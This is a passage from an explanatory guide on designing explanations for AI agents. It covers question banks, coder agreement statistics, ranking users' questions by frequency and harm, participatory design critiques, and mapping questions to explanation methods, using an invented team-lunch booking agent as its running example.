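- Four concern results: their source, scope and number, and why some appear before the user has done anything.
- Three concern the system's background: what updates have changed, whether it learns from this user, and who is responsible for it.

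In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) extended the bank for people with little knowledge of AI. They interviewed 24 people who had to vote on adopting either the Austrian employment algorithm or a health wristband for older people. Participants asked whatever they liked for 15 minutes, then had another 15 minutes with a shortened version of the bank. The resulting XAI Novice Question Bank adds questions about why an organisation wants the system, what will happen once it is in use, who is responsible, what it costs and how someone could misuse it.

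Both extensions added a question about responsibility, although one study involved art historians searching for pictures and the other involved job-seekers and retired people. The original question bank may have lacked this question because it started from algorithms, which can't supply the answer.

*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) offers a much longer bank of 112 questions. It covers the whole process of building a model, from the data to quality checks, and is for data scientists, analysts and experts in the field where the model is used. But *SimXAI* (2026), a study of conversational explanations, still took its question categories from the original bank.

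### What the bank leaves out for agents

Liao and colleagues designed the question bank for supervised machine learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples to make predictions. Someone who receives a prediction has usually seen everything the system did for them. But an agent may have taken twenty actions out of sight and have more planned, so people also ask what it has done and what it will do next.

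This table classifies the questions from the invented transcript, using both the bank and the categories that Wachowiak and colleagues built for robots.

| Cleaned question | Lines | XAI Question Bank | Robot categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did the agent choose this restaurant? | 1, 2 | Why | Why |
| Why didn't it phone the first restaurant? | 3 | Why not | Why (alternative not taken) |
| Why did it read the whole calendar? (implied, if Ana confirms it) | 4 | Why, loosely | Why |
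| Can it tell who is vegetarian? | 6 | Output, if about ability | Abilities or state of the environment |
| Who can open the list of dietary needs? | 7 | No match | No close match |
| Will it chase people who don't reply? | 8 | No match | Future actions |

The bank's why-questions carry over fairly well if "action" replaces "prediction". The bank most obviously lacks questions about what the agent did, such as "Did you power off the washing machine?" from the robot study. People also asked what the robot would do next ("Will you dry the dishes after washing them?") and who could control it ("Are other humans able to give you tasks?"). Lim and Dey's older scheme had a type for control questions, but the bank's nine categories do not include one.

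The robot categories also have gaps. For example, the question about the shared folder is about access to information the agent has created, and people have little reason to ask about that when a robot folds laundry. A team working on a software agent could start with both schemes and keep a category for questions that fit neither.

### Checking that two people classify alike

If only one person has classified the questions, nobody can tell whether the categories are clear or just make sense to that person. The usual check is for a second person to classify a sample using only the written definitions. The simplest measure is the percentage of questions on which they agree, but some of that agreement would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

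kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. To find chance agreement, researchers multiply the share of questions one person put in a category by the share the other person put in it, then add up the results for all categories.

In the robot study, a second person reclassified 96 questions, eight from each of the 12 categories, and agreed with the first on 79 per cent of them. Chance agreement would be about 8.3 per cent, because the categories were equally represented and so any category the second person picked at random had a 1 in 12 chance of matching the first person's.

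kappa = (0.79 − 0.083) ÷ (1 − 0.083) = 0.707 ÷ 0.917 ≈ 0.77

Wachowiak and colleagues report the same figure, with a confidence interval from 0.68 to 0.86. This is conventionally called "substantial" agreement. However, the even sample gives rare categories as much weight as common ones, so agreement across the full dataset could be higher or lower.

Kappa can look alarmingly low despite high agreement when one category is much larger than the others. Suppose two people each decide whether 100 questions are about control of the agent. Each says yes to five, but only one of these questions is the same. They agree on 92 questions, but the agreement expected by chance is 0.905 (0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95), so kappa is only 0.16. *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models* (2026) reports a real case with 93 per cent agreement and a kappa of 0.20. Gwet's AC1, a measure less affected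 by uneven categories, was 0.97.

That paper sensibly recommends reading several measures together, but looking at the disagreements is even more useful. In the invented example, the low kappa is a fair warning, because the two people hardly agree on which questions are about control. The 92 per cent agreement comes almost entirely from questions that neither of them thought were about control.

Kappa also doesn't measure how well the earlier steps were done. Two people can classify a list of questions identically even if whoever made the list missed half the questions in the transcripts. Both people must also use the same categories because, as *Multi-LLM Thematic Analysis with Dual Reliability Metrics* (2025) points out, kappa requires exact matches. If one person calls a category "next steps" and another calls it "future plans", kappa will count every question in it as a disagreement.

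### Disagreements that only the participant can settle

The 79 per cent agreement in the robot study works out at 76 of 96 questions, leaving 20 disagreements. The most common kind, with three cases, was over whether a question concerned the details of how the robot did a task or the robot's assessment of how well it went. Wachowiak and colleagues dealt with this by improving the definitions.

Better definitions can't settle every case. One participant wrote "Are you able to tell me if we're low on forks", which might be a question about what the robot can do or a polite way of asking about the forks. Wachowiak and colleagues conclude that only the participant could say which they meant. They suggest that future studies ask participants for an example of an answer that would satisfy them.

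Ben's question in line 6 has the same problem. He may want to hear "Yes, it can read the staff profiles", which requires the agent to have a record of its own permissions, or "Carla and Dev", which requires their dietary information. Asking "What would a good answer tell you?" during the session takes a few seconds. Afterwards, the team can message Ben while he still remembers what he meant. If he doesn't reply, it's better to keep both readings and mark the question as unresolved than to let two analysts vote on the meaning.

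### Using language models to classify questions

Language models can now apply a clear set of categories about as consistently as trained people, at least when speakers are direct. Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?*, tested 46 models and settings in April 2026. The models read 150 short accounts by fictional refugees and chose each speaker's main need from nine categories. The researchers measured agreement with a human standard using Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa. Thirty-two of the 46 reached 0.80, the usual threshold for reliable coding, and the best reached 0.92. The two human coders agreed with each other at 0.94.

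Settings mattered a good deal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.65 with its reasoning mode off and 0.84 with it on.

None of the 14 models that the researchers examined closely was consistently good at using "Other" for needs outside the categories. Thirteen had particular trouble recognising physical safety needs, which people often mention indirectly, and some labelled accounts as education just because they mentioned children. A model classifying questions might therefore miss Ana's remark about her calendar and force the question about the shared folder into whichever category looks closest.

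These results come from artificial accounts written by one of the tested models, and the lead organisation offers AI coding in its own software. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2026) used real messages, which are closer to a set of questions. Three people and five models classified 2,560 messages that teachers had sent to an AI service, using 72 codes and often giving a message more than one.

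The models' choices of codes overlapped much less with people's than people's did with one another (0.30 against 0.52, where 1 means identical sets of codes). Even so, an education expert who compared pairs of classifications without knowing who had made them preferred the human version in 51.5 per cent of the cases with a clear preference and the model's in 48.5 per cent. The difference between models was larger; the expert preferred Claude Opus 4.8 to the human coders in 59 per cent of cases, but Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 37 per cent.

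For 12 codes, the expert tended to side with the models, which had detected things that people missed. For another 15, people did much better, mainly because the codes depended on an intention that the teacher had implied but not stated. The exact numbers may not carry over to other studies, since they come from only one expert and one set of codes. Even so, the results are a good reason not to treat agreement between two people as proof that they are right, since both may have missed the same thing.

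Neither study used group discussions, where a remark like "same as hers" counts as a question only if the reader knows what she asked. People can classify fifty or a hundred questions themselves in an afternoon, and a model is more useful for searching the transcript for questions they missed. A model can save much more work once the agent is running and thousands of typed questions arrive. *From App Features to Explanation Needs* (2025) describes the same order in research on app reviews, where people first classified explanation needs by hand and later work automated their detection.

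*Beyond the Townhall* (2026), a study of public participation in urban planning, offers a workable classification procedure. The researchers refined their definitions until a model could apply them as they did. Two models then classified the material separately, a third resolved disagreements, and two of the researchers independently reviewed the result. If both researchers rejected the models' choice and agreed on another, their choice replaced it. A team using this procedure for questions should also have a person read everything under "Other" and every implied question, and check that any words a model quotes appear in the transcript.

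Participants who agreed to a recording may not have agreed to let an outside company process their words. The team can ask for that permission on the consent form or run a downloadable model on its own server. One such model, GPT-oss-120b, scored 0.88 in the test by Marston and colleagues.

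## Deciding which questions the system should answer first

A team that has classified its questions usually has more than it has the resources to answer, so it needs a rule for ranking them. Different rules can produce very different lists. No published focus-group study appears to report, for a large set of questions, both how often people asked each kind and how much they cared about the answer. The best figures come from a survey about household robots by Wachowiak and colleagues. Participants wrote their questions alone and never discussed them, so the results are more useful for comparing ranking rules than for predicting what a focus group would ask.

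### What people wanted to ask household robots

The 100 participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Their average age was 32, and only four had ever programmed a robot. Each person watched four or five short videos and read two reports, chosen at random from 15 videos and 7 reports. The videos came from public demonstrations and showed robots folding laundry, cooking or feeding a cat. The reports listed what a robot had done while its owner was out, and a few included a failure such as a broken plate.

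After each video or text, participants wrote their questions and rated the importance of each one from 1 (not at all important) to 5 (extremely important). They wrote 1,893 questions in total, an average of 19 each.

| Category | Example from the survey | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution details | What kind of ingredients did you put in the salad? | 417 | 21.4% |
| Abilities | Can you do that faster? | 245 | 12.6% |
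| Assessment of its own work | Is it cooked enough to be safe to eat? | 209 | 10.7% |
| Why | Why did you put the eggs in the fridge? | 190 | 9.8% |
| State of the environment | Was the cat afraid of you? | 157 | 8.1% |
| Time | How long did it take you to tidy the room? | 126 | 6.5% |
| How it knew | How do you know the difference between clean and dirty dishes? | 125 | 6.4% |
| Mental state | Did you enjoy the task? | 120 | 6.2% |
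| Potential problems | What happens if you drop a piece of clothing? | 118 | 6.1% |
| How it decided | How did you pick the lunchbox items? | 106 | 5.4% |
| Future actions | Does the rug need to be vacuumed? | 83 | 4.3% |
| Technical details | Do you need to be charged? | 52 | 2.7% |

The counts add up to 1,948, presumably because some questions fell into two categories.

Questions about potential problems ranked ninth in frequency but first in importance, with an average rating of 4.01. Questions about how the robot knew something were second in importance, at 3.95. Why-questions averaged 3.58, and only questions about the robot's mental state rated lower, at 3.53. These averages are adjusted for differences in ratings between people and between scenes. The 0.43 gap between questions about potential problems and why-questions is very unlikely to be due to chance.

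But participants rated only their own questions, so someone who didn't ask what the robot would do if it dropped a plate couldn't rate how important that question was. The low count is also open to doubt, because people watching a robot succeed have little reason to ask about failure. Wachowiak and colleagues say they would like to add videos of robots making errors.

Execution details accounted for 36 per cent of the questions about texts but only 16 per cent of those about videos, where people could see most of the details for themselves. The videos drew more questions about the robot's abilities and mental state. The overall figure of 21.4 per cent for execution details therefore depends on the mix of material, and would have been 26 per cent if half the questions had come from texts. Wachowiak and colleagues suggest that the texts are closer to the situation of someone who comes back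 after the robot has finished, which is also how people use many software agents.

People's questions also differed with their experience of robots. The 76 people who rated their experience at 3 or below on a seven-point scale devoted 23.3 per cent of their questions to execution details and 9.8 per cent to the state of the environment, compared with 15.7 and 3.1 per cent for the other 24. The more experienced group gave a larger share to potential problems (by 4.6 percentage points) and to how the robot decided (by 3.5). Wachowiak and colleagues report no statistical test of these differences, and 24 people is a small group. Still, an overall ranking from this survey mostly reflects what novices asked, so it would suit a company selling to first-time buyers better than one selling to care homes with trained staff.

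### Multiplying frequency by importance

An obvious way to combine the two measures is to multiply them. The table shows the product for each of the seven categories that featured in statistically significant differences in importance.

| Category | Count | Average importance | Count × importance | Count × points above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities | 245 | 3.64 | 892 | 157 |
| Assessment of its own work | 209 | 3.86 | 807 | 180 |
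| Why | 190 | 3.58 | 680 | 110 |
| How it knew | 125 | 3.95 | 494 | 119 |
| Potential problems | 118 | 4.01 | 473 | 119 |
| Time | 126 | 3.63 | 457 | 79 |
| Mental state | 120 | 3.53 | 424 | 64 |

Multiplying the number of questions in each category by their average importance rating ranks the categories in almost the same order as counting the questions, except among categories of similar size. This is because the largest of the 12 categories has eight times as many questions as the smallest, while the highest average rating is only 14 per cent above the lowest. For example, why-questions score 680 and potential problems 473, even though participants considered potential problems more important. To match why-questions, potential problems would need an average rating of about 5.8, but the maximum is 5.

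The result also depends on where the scale starts. A question its author rated "not at all important" still adds one point to its category. The last column counts only the points above 3, the middle of the scale, which moves potential problems slightly ahead of why-questions. There is no good reason to prefer either version, because nobody knows whether a question rated 4 matters twice as much as one rated 2. If such a small change reverses the order of two categories, the team should treat them as tied.

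Category boundaries matter just as much. Questions about things going wrong appear in several places in the survey's scheme. Besides the 118 about potential problems, 43 ask whether the robot made sure it was acting correctly or safely, 38 whether it got things right, 21 about problems during the task, 24 about the details of failures and 26 about why it failed. Together they make 270, or slightly fewer if some questions appear twice. As a single category, they would be the second largest, ahead of abilities.

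People also differ in how generously they rate. A typical participant's overall level was 0.58 points above or below the average, which is more than the 0.48 between the highest and lowest categories. This doesn't show that people disagreed about which categories mattered most, because the statistical model makes the same adjustment to all of one person's ratings. But it is a serious problem for a small group in which different people raise different subjects. Suppose three people in a session of six ask about potential problems and the other three ask why-questions. If their rating habits vary as much as those in the survey, the habits alone would typically separate the two averages by about half a point:

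0.58 × √(1/3 + 1/3) ≈ 0.47

Enthusiasm for robots probably explains part of this, since people with more positive attitudes towards them tended to give higher ratings. A team can avoid most of the problem by asking everyone to rate the same list and comparing each rating with that person's own average. It could also give each person ten points to share among the questions, so that nobody can rate everything as extremely important.

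### Ranking by the harm of leaving a question unanswered

Importance ratings measure how much people want an answer, but not what happens if they don't get one. A team can score that harm separately. If it judges that an unanswered question about potential problems does twice as much harm on average as an unanswered why-question, potential problems score 236 (118 × 2) against 190 for why-questions, and the order reverses. This happens whenever the harm score for potential problems is more than about 1.6 times as high. Because a burnt kitchen is far more than twice as bad as a creased shirt, a harm scale can easily include differences of that size.

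Scoring individual questions is better still, because a category can contain both serious and trivial ones. The questions below come from the survey, but the consequences and scores are illustrative. A score of 3 means injury or serious loss, 2 means wasted money or time, and 1 means annoyance.

| Question | Category | What could happen without an answer | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| What kind of ingredients did you put in the salad? | Execution details | A guest with an allergy eats nuts | 3 |
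| Is it cooked enough to be safe to eat? | Assessment of its own work | Someone gets food poisoning | 3 |
| Are other humans able to give you tasks? | Technical details | A child tells the robot to turn on the cooker | 3 |
| Why did you throw away the milk immediately instead of asking me first? | Why | The robot throws away more good food | 2 |
| What happens if you drop a piece of clothing? | Potential problems | A clean shirt needs washing again | 1 |
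| Can you do that faster? | Abilities | The owner waits longer than necessary | 1 |

The question about who can give the robot tasks comes from the smallest category in the survey, so a team that worked through the categories from largest to smallest would reach it last. A team that ranked questions by harm would put it in the top group. Ranking by harm would move the question about dropped clothing down the list, even though participants rated its category highest.

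After sorting questions by level of harm, the team can rank those at each level by how many people asked them. A question about food poisoning that one person asked then comes before a question about speed that a hundred people asked.

This rule depends on somebody imagining the harm. Developers may not think of the guest with an allergy, and participants may not know that visitors can give the robot instructions. Participants and someone with safety expertise should therefore score the questions separately and discuss any large differences, preferably before anyone mentions how much work the answers would take. They should also consider whether an answer is the best protection. A guest who doesn't know that a robot made the salad won't ask it about nuts, so a label on the bowl would be safer than a robot that only explains when asked.

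### Votes, separate lists and reserved places

A private vote at the end of a session is quick, and participants can see the result. But it favours whichever kind of user is most common in the room. If Skillsync's ten company users and five college users had voted together, a question chosen by every college user would have lost to one chosen by six company users.

Separate rankings for each type of user prevent this. Medical researchers have plenty of experience with such rankings through the James Lind Alliance (JLA), a British organisation that helps patients, carers and clinicians agree on which questions research should answer. In its usual process, a steering group that represents patients, carers and clinicians equally collects questions through a survey and removes any that existing research has already answered. A wide range of people then help to shorten the list, and a workshop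 settles the final order. A design team could likewise remove questions that the interface already answers clearly.

A Dutch project on juvenile arthritis, described in the JLA guidebook, shows why separate lists are useful. Few children under 15 had answered the first survey, so the organisers held two focus groups with children aged 10 to 13, which produced about 90 more questions. A year later, two more groups of children agreed on their own top five. The organisers took this list to the final workshop alongside the top tens from patients, parents and clinicians. One question that had dropped out of the overall top ten returned partly because the children had ranked it first, which a single combined vote would not have shown.

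A design team that can't hold a workshop could take the top remaining question from each group's list in turn until the priority list is full. This gives a small group as many questions as a large one, which is fair if the system seriously affects both but harder to defend if one group will hardly use it.

A serious question that only one person asked may be dropped under either voting or separate lists, so the team can reserve places for such questions. If the team can answer ten questions in the first version, it might keep two places for the questions with the highest harm scores, however few people asked them. Any participant could nominate a question by describing a specific way in which someone could come to harm. Without that requirement, people would probably nominate questions that had just lost the vote.

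In the invented session about the agent that booked a team lunch, two people asked why it had chosen the restaurant, and only Carla asked who could open the list of dietary needs. The list might reveal a colleague's medical condition, so her question is a good candidate for a reserved place, although a more popular question would then have to wait.

### Who makes the decision

In the design process that Liao and colleagues describe, users supply the questions and designers rank them, optionally with the rest of the product team. In their hospital project, the designers and researchers ranked the categories by the number of questions in each. Users returned later to comment on the design.

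In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) reviewed 80 research papers about AI projects that used participatory methods, and interviewed 12 of the papers' authors. All 80 projects gave participants a say in the user interface, which can include the explanations. Only 8 let participants influence technical choices about the model, and none let them decide against using AI. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the projects. Of the 68 projects that asked people about their preferences or values, 57 consulted them only once.

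A study of users' questions can easily let participants influence what the agent explains but not what it does. If someone asks why the lunch agent read her whole calendar, the team may eventually get the agent to explain this very well without changing how much of the calendar it reads.

Critics argue that this can be worse than not asking at all. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn of "participation-washing". They point to cities that require workshops before approving a building project, and say experts may run these without taking people's needs into account. They say that people's contributions to AI systems are work, and call for consent, compensation and, where the aim is justice, long-term partnerships.

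Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, trace the problem much further back, to colonial administrations that used local rulers to make their authority look legitimate. They quote Sherry Arnstein, who wrote in 1969 that participation without a redistribution of power is "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless" and lets those in charge claim to have considered every side. *The urban right to AI* (2026) similarly criticises AI projects that invite public feedback "without decision rights".

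How much the choice of which questions to answer first matters depends on whether people can refuse the agent. Someone who dislikes a household robot's explanations can return it. A job-seeker whose score affects what help they receive has no such choice, and neither does an employee whose manager has given an agent access to everyone's calendar. Being able to ask the agent questions does not adequately replace their being able to refuse it.

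Developers can reasonably reply that someone has to consider cost and feasibility. Some answers need data that the agent can't collect, and participants usually don't know which. In the hospital project, clinicians asked which patients the system might work less well for. The engineers doubted they could describe these patients in general terms that were both accurate and useful, so the team decided to show how uncertain the system was about each prediction. This answered a slightly different question, but it was better than promising an answer the team might not be able to give.

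Time is limited too. One person Delgado and colleagues interviewed admitted that "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", but thought this was better than nothing. Another described having to "fight more with management" to make users' interests a priority. Delgado and colleagues don't claim that every project should hand control to its participants, and few people would want to attend every design meeting for a product such as a robot vacuum cleaner.

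Liao and colleagues suggest that the product team vote on a grid with value to users on one axis and feasibility on the other. This is a sensible way to find useful answers that are easy to build, but an answer that is hard to build can drop out of the plan without anyone recording how much users wanted it. Skillsync's developers built the glossary first partly because it took little work, although participants had asked more questions about tasks. Birhane and colleagues add that cost-benefit analysis can make participation itself look wasteful, because benefits such as shared knowledge are gradual and hard to measure.

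Three workshops held in 2025 show that participants can easily miss the discussion that matters. Schneiders, Kiden and colleagues (2026), in *Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design*, invited eight members of the public to one workshop and six to another. These participants built 14 models of imaginary AI agents from materials such as Lego and Play-Doh. In a third workshop, 43 people, including officials, AI experts and industry representatives, discussed whether the agents were feasible and what it would take to build them.

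Each workshop had new participants, so the people who had invented the agents didn't hear the experts discuss them. Schneiders and colleagues think those people might have benefited from hearing the discussion, and suggest involving the same participants throughout. They also found it hard to agree with participants on what words such as "agent" meant without influencing their views, and to turn imaginative ideas into something engineers could build. These are reflections on three workshops, not a test of different methods, but the advice to keep the same participants is easy to follow.

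A team could have participants score each question for importance, participants and a safety specialist score it for harm, and engineers estimate how much work it would take to answer. Two or three participants would then attend the meeting where the team combines these scores, and one named person would make the final decision and give reasons. The amount of work could delay an answer but would not reduce the harm score. If a serious question would take too much work to answer, the team should ask whether the agent is ready to do the task at all; for example, a robot shouldn't serve chicken if it can't tell whether the meat is cooked through.

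This would still leave the developers with the last word, but it would give participants a point at which they could change the outcome. *Voices in the Loop* (2026), which maps participatory AI projects, uses the presence of such a point as its main criterion for counting a project as participatory.

### Showing participants what happened to their questions

Participants need to see which questions the team dropped and why, as well as which ones it answered. Most teams publish only the answered questions, if they publish anything. A single page is enough for a small study. The example page continues the lunch agent example and supposes that Ana, when asked about her remark on the calendar, said she objected to the access.

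| What people said | People | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can open the list of dietary needs? | 1 | Answer in the first version | Reserved place, because the list may reveal medical conditions |
| Why did the agent choose this restaurant? | 2 | Answer in the first version | The question most people asked |
| Why didn't it phone the first restaurant? | 1 | Answer later, but start recording now | The explanation will take time to build, and nobody can recover missing records |
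| Will it chase people who don't reply? | 1 | No separate answer | The invitation screen will show when it sends reminders |
| "Hang on, it went through my whole calendar." | 1 | Limit access to dates the user selects | An objection to what the agent did, which an explanation would not resolve |

The third row separates answering a question from recording the data needed to answer it. A question that narrowly misses the list may still justify a new entry in the log, as long as the extra data doesn't create a privacy problem.

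The page should also state the ranking rule, the number and type of participants, how the team recruited and paid them, and who made the final decision. In a small group, colleagues may guess who asked what, so the team should check with participants before quoting them.

Teams on larger projects may want something more formal. Mushkani (2026), in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, studied documents from four urban AI projects and found that the documents described participation mainly in prose, which made it hard to link a contribution to a particular change. Mushkani proposes a "Participation Ledger", a database that links each contribution to the change it led to and to a test that developers can repeat on later versions. For instance, if Carla's question led to a new answer about file access, the test would check that the next version still gave it. The ledger also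 records consent, payment and how people joined the project. Mushkani has checked the format of the records but has not yet evaluated the ledger in a live project. The ledger concentrates on changes, so a team using it should add an entry for each question that led to no change.

Better records may not help people whose requests don't fit the records' categories. Pandey and Saxena (2026) call this the "legibility trap". *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* analyses 22 documents about a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, a police surveillance programme in Detroit and rules on surveillance technology in Oakland. The consultation in Detroit was fully documented but changed nothing. Pandey and Saxena argue that official records tend to keep comments that fit the institution's categories and lose the ones that challenge it most, such as demands not to use a system at all.

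These were public systems with power over people's families and freedom, so the findings may not apply fully to an office assistant. But a question set also misses objections like "it shouldn't do that", because they aren't questions, so Ana's objection has its own row.

Pandey and Saxena would probably say that a new row is not enough if the developers can mark it "noted" and change nothing. They point out that the trade unions behind early Scandinavian participatory design could put pressure on an employer from outside the project. An employer introducing an agent could let a staff representative block the agent's access to certain data until the company has dealt with an objection. Mushkani's ledger gives a similar power to authorised community members, who can use "Capability Vouchers" to restrict or pause part of a system.

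The team should send the page to participants before development begins, while their objections can still change the plan. It should send an updated copy with the first release, marking any answers it promised but did not build.

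## Matching each question to an explanation the system can generate

Once a team has chosen which questions to answer, it has to work out what information each answer needs and whether the agent keeps it. Small differences in wording can change what information is needed. "How do you choose a restaurant?" is about the agent's design, so one written answer will do for everybody. To answer "How did you choose this restaurant?", the agent needs a record of the search that led to that choice.

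### Seven kinds of question

| Kind of question | Information needed | Method | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did it do? | Every action, with its time and result | Summary of the action log | The log is too long to read, or leaves out side effects |
| Why this and not that? | The options open at the time and what ruled each one out | Contrastive explanation | The answer deals with an alternative the user didn't have in mind |
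| What if? | Conditions at the time, and a way to rerun the decision | Simulation or counterfactual | The simulator behaves differently from the real world |
| How sure is it? | Past confidence levels and how often the agent was right | Calibrated confidence | The figure is just something a language model wrote |
| What can it do? | Permissions, tools and test results for the current version | List of tested capabilities | The list describes what the developers intended, or an old version |
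| How does it work? | Goals, procedures and concepts | Design model | A general description passes for the reason behind one decision |
| How does it catch errors? | The checks it runs and how they did in tests | Test records | A check exists, but nobody has tried it on a real error |

An action log lists what the software did as it went along. Jang and Sundar, in *Less Interaction But More Explanation*, suggest an account of an agent's actions should cover how it interpreted the goal, what it planned, which steps it took, which tools it used, and what it produced along the way. But they think ChatGPT's agent mode shows more steps than people can review, so a short summary with links to the full entries is better.

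A contrastive explanation gives only the differences between what the agent did and what the user expected it to do. If the agent chose between two restaurants that were both open on Friday, the explanation would leave out the opening days but include the fact that only one had a table for nine.

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened under other conditions. To generate one for a classifier, which sorts inputs into categories, developers can change an input and get a new prediction almost at once. For an agent, they need a simulator or some way to replay the run, because one change can affect every later step.

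An agent's confidence is calibrated if it matches results, so that, for example, the agent is right about 80 per cent of the time when it is 80 per cent confident. Developers can check this only by recording outcomes. Asking a language model how sure it is doesn't replace that check. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) tested statements such as "I'm uncertain" and found that a different framing could change them even when the state they were supposed to describe stayed the same.

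Developers list the agent's tested capabilities by running each version on a fixed set of tasks and recording which tasks it completes. Permissions alone aren't enough, because an agent that can open staff profiles may still misread "no red meat" as vegetarian.

A design model describes the agent independently of any particular run. In the TMK models that Goel and colleagues use, each method breaks a task into subtasks, which have their own methods. This breakdown continues down to a single action, a piece of knowledge or an exchange with the user.

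Test records show whether the agent's safeguards work. For example, developers can make a booking form fail on purpose and record whether the agent detects the failure.

### The mapping for classifiers

Liao and colleagues published a similar guide in 2021, based on the categories of the XAI Question Bank. This is a condensed version.

| Question | What the explanation contains | Example techniques |
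|---|---|---|
| How (overall) | The features or rules that matter most across the whole model | Global feature importance, partial dependence plots, decision-tree surrogates |
| Why | The features, rules or similar cases behind one prediction | LIME, SHAP, Anchors, ProtoDash |
| Why not | What would have to change to get the other prediction, or typical cases that got it | CEM, prototype counterfactuals, ProtoDash |
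| How to be that | Small changes that would alter the prediction | CEM, counterfactuals, DiCE |
| How to still be this | Ranges or rules that keep the prediction the same | CEM, Anchors |
| What if | The new prediction after a change the user asks about | Partial dependence plots, ALE, What-If Tool |
| Performance | Accuracy, uncertainty, strengths and limitations | Precision, recall, Uncertainty Quantification 360, model cards |
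| Data | Source, size, coverage and possible biases of the training data | FactSheets, datasheets |
| Output | What the system produces and how to use it | FactSheets, model cards |

LIME and SHAP score how much each feature contributed to a prediction, such as how much sneezing and headache contributed to the prediction of flu. CEM and DiCE look for small changes that would produce a different prediction, and ProtoDash finds similar cases. For the last three rows, the team mostly needs good documentation and test results.

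Liao and colleagues call the guide a suggestion and limit it, like the question bank, to standard supervised machine learning. They focused on techniques that existing toolkits already offered.

The guide can still help with a part of an agent that makes a single prediction. For example, the auto-reply app that Jain and colleagues studied had to predict whether its user was busy, and feature scores could explain that prediction quite well. But like the question bank, the guide has no row for an agent's past or future actions. Its techniques for why-questions look for the cause in one input, whereas an agent may fail at step 12 because of something it misread at step 3.

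Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) tried both settings in *From Features to Actions*. They first trained two classifiers to pick out IT jobs from job advertisements. When they altered the data slightly, the ranking of important features changed little for the simpler classifier (a correlation of 0.86) and changed more for the neural network (0.61).

They then studied an agent doing 50 airline customer-service tasks. A language model checked the log of each run for six kinds of problem, such as choosing the wrong tool or losing track of the state of the booking. The agent succeeded in 37.5 per cent of the runs where it had lost track, compared with 73.5 per cent of the others. SHAP could rank the six problems by importance across all the runs, but it could not show where a particular run had gone wrong, so someone had to read the log to find out.

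This comparison is a little unfair to SHAP, which the researchers applied to a small model that predicted success from the six marks. SHAP couldn't have identified an individual step because the model had no data on them. The numbers also need checking, because the percentages imply 31 successful runs while the paper reports 28 elsewhere. Still, anyone who wants to know why one booking failed has to know what happened during it.

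When people ask why a language-model agent took an action, they may want to know which earlier piece of text led to it. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) treats this as a ranking task. The method must rank everything that came before the action, including the user's messages, tool results, stored memories and system instructions, by how much each part contributed. This requires the agent to keep those texts.

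### Eight questions about a team lunch

The invented agent that booked a team lunch shows how to use the table of seven kinds. Suppose the developers check the prototype's log of the run that participants saw. For each action, the log has the time, the tool and whether the tool worked. The developers left out the results of the agent's searches to save space.

| Question | Kind | Data the answer requires | Can the prototype answer? |
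|---|---|---|---|
| What did you do while I was out? | What it did | All actions, with times and results | Yes |
| Why this restaurant and not the Thai one? | Why this and not that | The shortlist and what the agent compared | No, it didn't save the search results |
| Why didn't you phone when the form broke? | Why this and not that | The options at that moment and why it passed over the phone | No, it can make calls, but nothing shows whether it considered one |
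| What if we'd gone on Thursday? | What if | Calendars and free tables for Thursday, as they stood then | No, it can only look up what is free now |
| How sure are you that they can handle a nut allergy? | How sure | The source of the claim and how often similar claims were right | No, nobody has checked its earlier claims |
| Can you tell who's vegetarian? | What it can do | Access to staff profiles and test results | Yes |
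| How do you choose a date? | How it works | The procedure in the design model | Yes |
| How would you notice if a booking failed? | How errors are caught | The check and its test results | Partly, because the tests never included a form that freezes |

The prototype can't answer four of the eight questions, and each needs a different remedy. For the question about the Thai restaurant, the developers can save the shortlist with the price, distance and free tables that the agent saw. If the searches cover colleagues' calendars, this may mean keeping more personal data, so the developers should save only what the answer needs.

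The phone call is harder to explain because a language model may produce its next action without listing options first. The developers could instruct it to write down alternatives before it acts, but the list would be the model's own account and might be incomplete. They can at least record which tools were available.

The true answer to the question about Thursday may be "I only checked Friday." The agent could save its results for every date it searched, but it would have none for Thursday if it never searched that day.

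The developers couldn't answer the question about the allergy by adding entries to this run's log, because calibration needs results from many bookings. Until they have those results, the agent could show what the restaurant's website says about nuts and when the agent read it. It should also suggest that somebody phone the restaurant.

Some questions fit none of the seven kinds. For example, when Carla asks who can open the list of dietary needs, the agent can look up the answer in the shared folder's settings. But it can tell her who could open the list last week only if someone kept the old settings.

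### Ask-TMK: answers from a model of the design

AskJill could only retrieve answers that people had written in advance. In *Combining Cognitive and Generative AI for Self-explanation in Interactive AI Agents*, Sushri, Dass and colleagues (2024) also used a design model but had a language model write the answers. Their system, Ask-TMK, answers questions about VERA, the online laboratory where learners simulate ecosystems.

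VERA's core developers wrote the TMK model by hand, using the software's documentation. The top task is to finish an ecology experiment, and below it are tasks such as editing a model or finishing a simulation. Each method is a series of states with rules for moving between them. Ask-TMK then works in three stages:

1. **Classification.** GPT-3.5 Turbo decides whether the question is about a method, about something else in the design, or impossible to answer. For a question about a method, the system loads only the tasks and methods. For other questions it can answer, it loads the whole model.
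2. **Retrieval.** A similarity search compares the question with the descriptions in the TMK model and returns the four closest.
3. **Writing.** GPT-3.5 Turbo drafts an answer from these descriptions and refines it. Its instructions are to use only the material supplied and to admit when the answer isn't there.

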